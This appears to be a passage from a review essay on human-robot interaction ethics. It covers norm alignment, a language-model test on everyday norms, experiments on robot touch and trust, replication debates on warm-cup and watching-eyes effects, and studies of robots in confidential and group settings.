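In words, removing everything robot R can do from everything task α requires should leave nothing. Wilson and colleagues printed ≠ instead of =, so their robot would offer to help only with tasks that were beyond its abilities. This is evidently a slip, but it also illustrates a benefit of verification, because a reader can find the mistake in an explicit rule before anyone builds the robot.

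They also described how Walter might simulate the consequences of each choice many times. Helping without asking clears the field fastest. Never helping is slower but predictable, and Oscar may come to trust that Walter won't touch anything it wasn't assigned. This would matter if some of the balls released a poisonous gas when touched. Asking takes a moment, but it lets Oscar explain that the orange balls need careful handling or that he wants the exercise.

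Wilson and colleagues had not implemented either approach, and they supplied Oscar's feelings themselves. In their simulation, he is embarrassed if the other team has to wait, and proud if it arrives late and he has finished alone. Someone else in his position might be delighted to go home early, so the robot would need evidence about how real people react. "Beyond Moral Dilemmas" asked the field to collect that kind of evidence a year later.

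### Whose norms apply

The two lines of research therefore partly support each other. Studies of people can show engineers which norms a robot needs, and explicit norms can keep the robot from exploiting people's feelings. But a robot that follows explicit norms has to know whose norms they are. Briggs and colleagues treat it as a plain mistake for the care-home robot to follow the resident to her room, because its duty is to stay in the common area. The resident in the 2017 scenario makes a similar request, but Arnold and Scheutz leave open whether the resident, the family or the staff should prevail.

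In the Tufts Now interview, Scheutz says he prefers the term "norm alignment" to "value alignment" because machines have no values. He thinks engineers should begin with the law and broad principles, such as not killing, not stealing and being polite, and the robot should then pick up local norms. His laboratory's robots also have built-in access controls. A robot accepts new facts from trusted people, but other people cannot change its beliefs this way. These controls determine whom the robot obeys without establishing whether it should obey those people, and whoever assigns the access levels at a senior centre has already decided a good deal about whose interests come first.

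Arnold and Scheutz (2022) gave a more ambitious answer in *Extended Norms*. They drew on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, that a person's thinking can include things outside the head, such as a notebook used to store memories. They argued that a norm can likewise lie partly outside the robot. External cues help to support it, and people and robots work out what it requires as they share information, trust one another and revise their plans. They may even have to negotiate whether the norm applies to the situation.

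This suits the flood-rescue team well. No programmer could list in advance when a robot should contradict a volunteer in public, but a team could agree after the first day that the robot will report conflicting information to the leader in private. The robot would then follow that agreement even though nobody had programmed it beforehand.

Negotiation suits the senior centre less well. The resident goes to the robot to keep the matter from family and doctors, so the people with a stake in the outcome cannot negotiate. Even if they were all present, the others might listen less to a frail resident than to a doctor. Negotiation can show whose norms a group has accepted, but that doesn't establish that the group was fair.

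The proposal also complicates the 2016 standard. An inspector can verify reasoning an engineer has put into a robot, but not an agreement a rescue team has yet to make. The two positions are compatible if inspectors verify how the robot takes part in negotiations: whose instructions it will accept, what it will refuse regardless of the group's decision, and whether it records why it changed course. The people involved would be responsible for the rest, and they would need to know that.

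### Testing language models on everyday norms

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they might offer robots a shortcut to local norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Tufts laboratory and a US Army research laboratory, tested whether models could use such norms to understand requests. For example, someone who asks for "the mug" probably wants the clean one when serving drinks, but a dirty one when washing up.

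The researchers wrote 120 short scenes and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected came first or tied for first. They then generated 9,000 variations of these scenes by changing details such as the room and the objects. The variations covered seven norms, such as not cleaning things that someone is using, and two conflicts, such as whether to deal with a hazard before a dirty dish.

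Twelve models then picked an object under three conditions. They received a description of the scene, the description with a translation into formal logic, or both of these with a list of the norms. The table gives the percentage of expected answers for four of the models.

| Model | Description | Description and logic | Description, logic and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
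| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

Across all twelve, the average score was about 44% with or without the logic and about 71% with the norms. Abrams and colleagues concluded that the models had a weak grasp of unstated norms but could usually follow norms that someone spelled out. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The test also used only text, without camera images or a robot.

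People did not agree on the answers either, which is a more serious difficulty. Even in the 51 scenes the researchers kept, only about half of the human responses picked the expected object alone, and about another third picked it along with others. For the conflict over what to tidy first in a library, 31% picked it alone. GPT-4.1's 57% is therefore poor evidence that it understands these norms less well than people do. The comparison is rough, though, because participants could choose several objects and the models were given more varied scenes.

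GPT-4.1's near-perfect score with the list is easier to interpret. The model could apply the norms once the researchers had decided which ones counted and which took priority. A senior centre could write a similar list for its robot, but the residents, relatives and staff would first have to agree on what to include.

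## What later studies show about touch, confidences and groups

Arnold and Scheutz had asked for research on touch, competing interests and groups. Within a year they had run an experiment on touch themselves.

### A pat on the back

For *Observing Robot Touch in Context*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) recruited 400 Americans online and analysed the answers of 332, after excluding people who did not finish or who misremembered whether the robot had touched anyone. Each participant watched one of eight short videos in which a person types information into a computer next to a PR2, a large robot with two arms. When the screen goes black, the robot either reassures the person that it can fix the problem or asks, "What did you do?" In half the videos it also touches the person gently on the back. The person is a man in four videos and a woman in the other four.

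Participants then rated the robot on twelve statements, some about its skill and the rest about its moral attitude, such as whether it tried to be fair. Touch raised the moral ratings, with a partial eta squared of .049, meaning that it accounted for about 5% of the variation in those ratings after excluding variation due to the other factors. The figure for the robot's tone was .034, so a hand on the back improved the moral ratings at least as much as speaking kindly did.

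Touch had no overall effect on the skill ratings, because its effect depended on whom the robot touched. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the robot's skills was 3.92 when it touched the man and 3.28 when it did not. For the woman, the averages were 3.69 with touch and 3.79 without. The robot had a male-sounding voice, and Arnold and Scheutz wondered whether viewers found it less appropriate for such a robot to touch a woman at work. But they had not predicted any gender effects and they tested many combinations of factors, so the result needed to be replicated.

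The fairness ratings bear most directly on their earlier worry about manipulation. Women watching the videos rated the rude robot 2.67 for fairness without touch and 3.56 with it. They rated the polite robot 3.54 without touch. A pat offset the rebuke in these ratings, although the rude robot had neither apologised nor explained anything.

In *A Touching Connection* (2021), Law, Malle and Scheutz used similar videos in three online studies to test whether touch affects trust. The first had 538 participants after exclusions and varied the robot's voice as well as its tone and the person's gender. The gender effects on trust did not reappear. Touch raised average trust from 4.30 to 4.63 on a 0-to-7 scale, mainly because viewers found the robot more comforting when it touched the person.

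Before the video, participants in the second study saw a photograph of the robot and the person shaking hands. The researchers hoped this would make the later touch seem more natural. In the third study, some participants also read that the robot was designed either to please customers or to make data entry efficient. The table gives the effect of touch as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A positive number means touch raised the rating.

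| Study and condition | Trust | Comforting | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (538 people) | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Second, after handshake (51 people) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Third, no stated purpose, no handshake | −0.04 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Third, no stated purpose, after handshake | −0.12 | not significant | not significant |
| Third, stated purpose, no handshake | −0.59 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
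| Third, stated purpose, after handshake | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The 0.23 in the first row is a small effect. A randomly chosen viewer who saw the touch would trust the robot more than one who did not about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The second study's trust result was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 51 people. In the third study, which had 335 participants, touch did not increase trust. Among those who had read about the robot's purpose, touch lowered average trust from 4.59 to 4.06, and the researchers attributed the drop to the touch seeming inappropriate.

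Law and colleagues suspected that stating the robot's purpose had narrowed people's ideas of what it should do. Their data give this limited support, because the descriptions made no significant difference to how comforting or inappropriate the robot seemed when they compared all the groups directly. They attributed the lack of a gain in trust to chance variation between samples and kept the hypothesis that touch can build trust by seeming comforting. That is possible, but the finding that touch seemed inappropriate was more consistent across the three studies. They advised designers to leave such gestures out for now, partly because a pat may lead people to trust a robot's other abilities without evidence of them.

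Participants in all these experiments watched videos of a robot touching somebody else. In the trust studies, the videos lasted about 20 seconds, even less than the half-hour session that Arnold and Scheutz wanted the field to move beyond. Video can also give misleading results. Law and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who watched a robot on a screen preferred hedged instructions, while people who met the robot preferred direct commands.

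Experiments with real contact have had mixed results. In the experiments Law and colleagues review, people worked longer at a monotonous task while a robot stroked their hand, and gave more to charity after a hug from a large robotic teddy bear. In one study, holding a robot's hand during a frightening film made no difference. In another, touch did not make people more generous, but it lowered their physiological stress and strengthened their sense of a bond with the robot.

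How people respond to a robot's touch seems to depend a great deal on the purpose of the touch. Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo's *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver* (2022) describes an experiment in which a robotic nurse wiped people's arms, telling some that it was cleaning them and others that it was comforting them. The sensation was the same, but people responded better to the cleaning. They also responded better when the robot gave no warning, possibly because the announcement startled them. This complicates the case for having robots ask for consent before touching people.

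Mazursky and colleagues found a similar preference in their own video study of 163 people. Viewers rated a robot's touch 7.3 out of 9 for appropriateness when the robot took a patient's temperature, and 4.5 when it patted a patient worried about migraines. Bathing someone may be as physical as more obviously intimate contact, as Arnold and Scheutz argued, but people seem readier to accept touch with a practical use. The living-room robot's reassuring pat therefore needs more justification than help after a fall. None of these experiments could show what a child would learn from years of such pats.

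### Warm cups and watching eyes

In their 2017 argument about the body, Arnold and Scheutz cited the finding about warm coffee and trust alongside another, that eyes painted on a trash bin can reduce littering.

Replications have cast doubt on the coffee-cup finding. In one of the original 2008 experiments, with 41 people, those who held hot coffee judged another person's personality to be warmer. In a second, with 53 people, those who held a heated pad were more likely to choose a reward for someone else. Lynott, Corker and colleagues repeated the heat-pad experiment three times in *Replication of "Experiencing physical warmth promotes interpersonal warmth" by Williams & Bargh* (2014), published three years before the Vienna paper. They found no effect among 861 people, according to FORRT's *Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, an entry in an online record of replications.

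The coffee cup result later failed to replicate. Chabris and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, repeated both experiments with 128 and 177 people. They found correlations of −.03 and .02, practically zero, compared with .28 and .31 in the original experiments.

The evidence on eyes is harder to judge. The study that Arnold and Scheutz cite took place in a coffee corner with an honesty box and did not involve a trash can. When the researchers put pictures of eyes on the wall, people paid more than when the pictures showed flowers. One of those researchers, Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, objected to two books that said the result had failed to replicate. He knew of no attempt to repeat the study directly. The failures to find an effect came mostly from laboratory games, where people already know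 that an experimenter is watching and tend to be generous anyway. He pointed to positive results from more natural settings, including a campaign against dog fouling.

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on two of the analyses behind the doubts. In these, Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled 26 and 27 experiments on generosity. Nettle replied that such analyses left out field studies like his. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, later covered a wider range of behaviour in 91 articles and found a small positive effect of 0.117, on a scale much like Cohen's d. They found no significant difference between types of experiment, which does not support Nettle's case for treating field studies separately. They also list an experiment on honesty near a robot that Arnold and Scheutz had cited.

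The 2017 argument doesn't depend on the coffee cup finding, but without it there is one less reason to expect strong effects from slight physical cues. The claim about the robot's warm lap, for instance, now needs evidence from studies of robots. Law and colleagues provide a little, mentioning a study in which holding a robot's warm hand during a horror film increased feelings of friendship and trust. The call to test temperature and texture directly is, if anything, more reasonable now that the borrowed findings look weak.

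### Secrets and shared robots

Researchers have written a good deal about robots and privacy, but there is much less evidence about robots that have obligations to several people at once. The study of secrets that Arnold and Scheutz cited in 2017 was about whether people would keep a robot's secret, whereas the resident at the senior centre wants the robot to keep a person's secret.

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes. They classified 25 of the papers as raising privacy. Their first list of values included the benefit that someone can be sincere with a robot because it has no feelings about what it hears, and the risk that the robot continuously collects personal data. The resident's late-evening conversation involves both, because the robot's lack of feelings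 makes it easy to confide in but doesn't protect what it records.

Abbo and colleagues revised the list after discussions with six experts in ethics and philosophy. The first version allowed "users or others" access to a robot's data, and the final version replaced "others" with people the users have selected. Under that wording, the resident would decide whether the family could learn what the robot had heard. But the list also includes safety, and a nurse could argue that the robot puts the resident at risk if it keeps silent about a serious symptom. The list helps a designer notice this conflict but doesn't resolve it.

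The behaviour of language models can vary with the wording of a request, the setting and the group of people involved. *Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) considers robots that run on such models and have to decide whom to help first. In one example, a guide robot in a busy station can help only one person at a time, but a tourist wants directions and a distressed traveller has lost a wallet.

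Ng proposes that the station approve a short menu of rules, such as helping the most urgent case first or serving people in order, and that staff choose one for the shift. When the robot makes the tourist wait, it states the rule and promises to return. The tourist can challenge the decision and ask for a member of staff, but cannot change the rule on the spot. The robot logs what happened so that others can review it. Ng rejects letting users set the priorities, because they could pressure one another or have to argue about fairness in a hurry.

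This would suit the other residents at the senior centre who want more time with the robot, because they could at least find out why it spends so long with one person. It suits the confidential conversation less well. If the robot announced that it was attending to an urgent need, everyone in the common area would learn that somebody had one, and the log would be one more record for the resident to worry about. The menu also depends on who approves it, and the centre's managers might not choose the same rules as its residents.

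Ng's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. She suggests comparing robots that apply a hidden rule, robots that state the rule, and robots that also let people challenge it. Researchers could study confidences similarly by comparing a robot that explains at the start who can read its records with one that doesn't. They could measure how much people disclose and whether those people later feel betrayed.

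### Robots in groups

Arnold and Scheutz wanted to know how people treat each other after working with a robot. Traeger and colleagues studied a similar question in *Vulnerable Robots Positively Shape Human Conversational Dynamics in a Human-Robot Team* (2020). In 51 groups, three people and a robot played 30 rounds of a cooperative game. At the end of each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark, such as admitting a mistake, made a neutral remark, or said nothing, depending on the group. People whose robot made vulnerable remarks talked to one another more and shared the conversation somewhat more evenly.

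This is good evidence that a robot can change relations between people, and the method resembles the group puzzle that Arnold and Scheutz proposed. It also suggests that if the flood-rescue team's robot admits it was wrong about one street, a volunteer might be more willing to speak up about the next. But players in a game have little to lose by speaking, and a rescue team might stop listening to a robot that often admits mistakes.

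In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer collaboration. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command-and-control exercises with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The researchers then gave each cadet a moral dilemma about a war, with five options that ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Sacrificing only civilians meant the fewest deaths, about four million instead of six million.

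Each cadet chose once without advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that the cadet minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. The proportions were almost identical for cadets advised by the robot (20 of 41) and by the human (10 of 21). Next, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answers.

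Tossell and colleagues concluded that the robot was as influential as the human, but their groups were too small to establish this firmly. The results are compatible with a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet also received the two recommendations in the same order, and nobody answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they thought again. The second recommendation also had an advantage, because most cadets already leaned towards protecting civilians.

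In their explanations, several cadets who had the robot doubted its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet cadets changed their minds about as often after the robot's advice as after the human's. If the advice caused these changes, a robot can influence a group's decisions without most people granting it any moral authority, and a questionnaire about trust might not detect this influence. Arnold and Scheutz had criticized reliance on such questionnaires for much the same reason.

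It is less clear that the three months mattered, because the researchers had no comparison group that took advice from an unfamiliar robot, and one cadet with a human assistant could not remember who the assistant was. Because each cadet answered the dilemma alone, the study also provides little evidence about whether cadets who worked with the robot consulted each other less, which was Arnold and Scheutz's main concern.

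### How the field received the paper

"Beyond Moral Dilemmas" has had a modest readership among researchers, with 35 citations as of July 2026 in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. It is not among the 43 papers in the review by Abbo and colleagues, but this is weak evidence of neglect, because their search required a word such as "home", "patient" or "education" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. "Beyond Moral Dilemmas" has none of the required words in those places.

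The review by Abbo and colleagues shows that the field discusses many of the subjects in "Beyond Moral Dilemmas". It classifies 17 of the 43 papers as considering whether robots might reduce people's contact with each other. Only three contain material on moral dilemmas, which the review set aside as outside its scope. Because the review looked for values that arise in interaction, the count cannot show that researchers have lost interest in dilemmas. Researchers also still ask how a robot should decide. De Pagter's *From EU Robotics and AI Governance to HRI Research* (2023) lists work on machines' moral competence as one of four complementary ways to bring ethics into the field, alongside designing robots around values.

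Mazursky and colleagues used the effect sizes from Arnold and Scheutz's touch experiment to work out how many participants they needed for their study of robot caregivers.

Researchers have made less progress in answering the call for longer studies. In 2025, Tossell and colleagues wrote that most research on robots' moral influence still consisted of brief laboratory encounters. Abbo and colleagues wrote the same year that the ethical concerns raised by both short- and long-term interaction remained underexplored.
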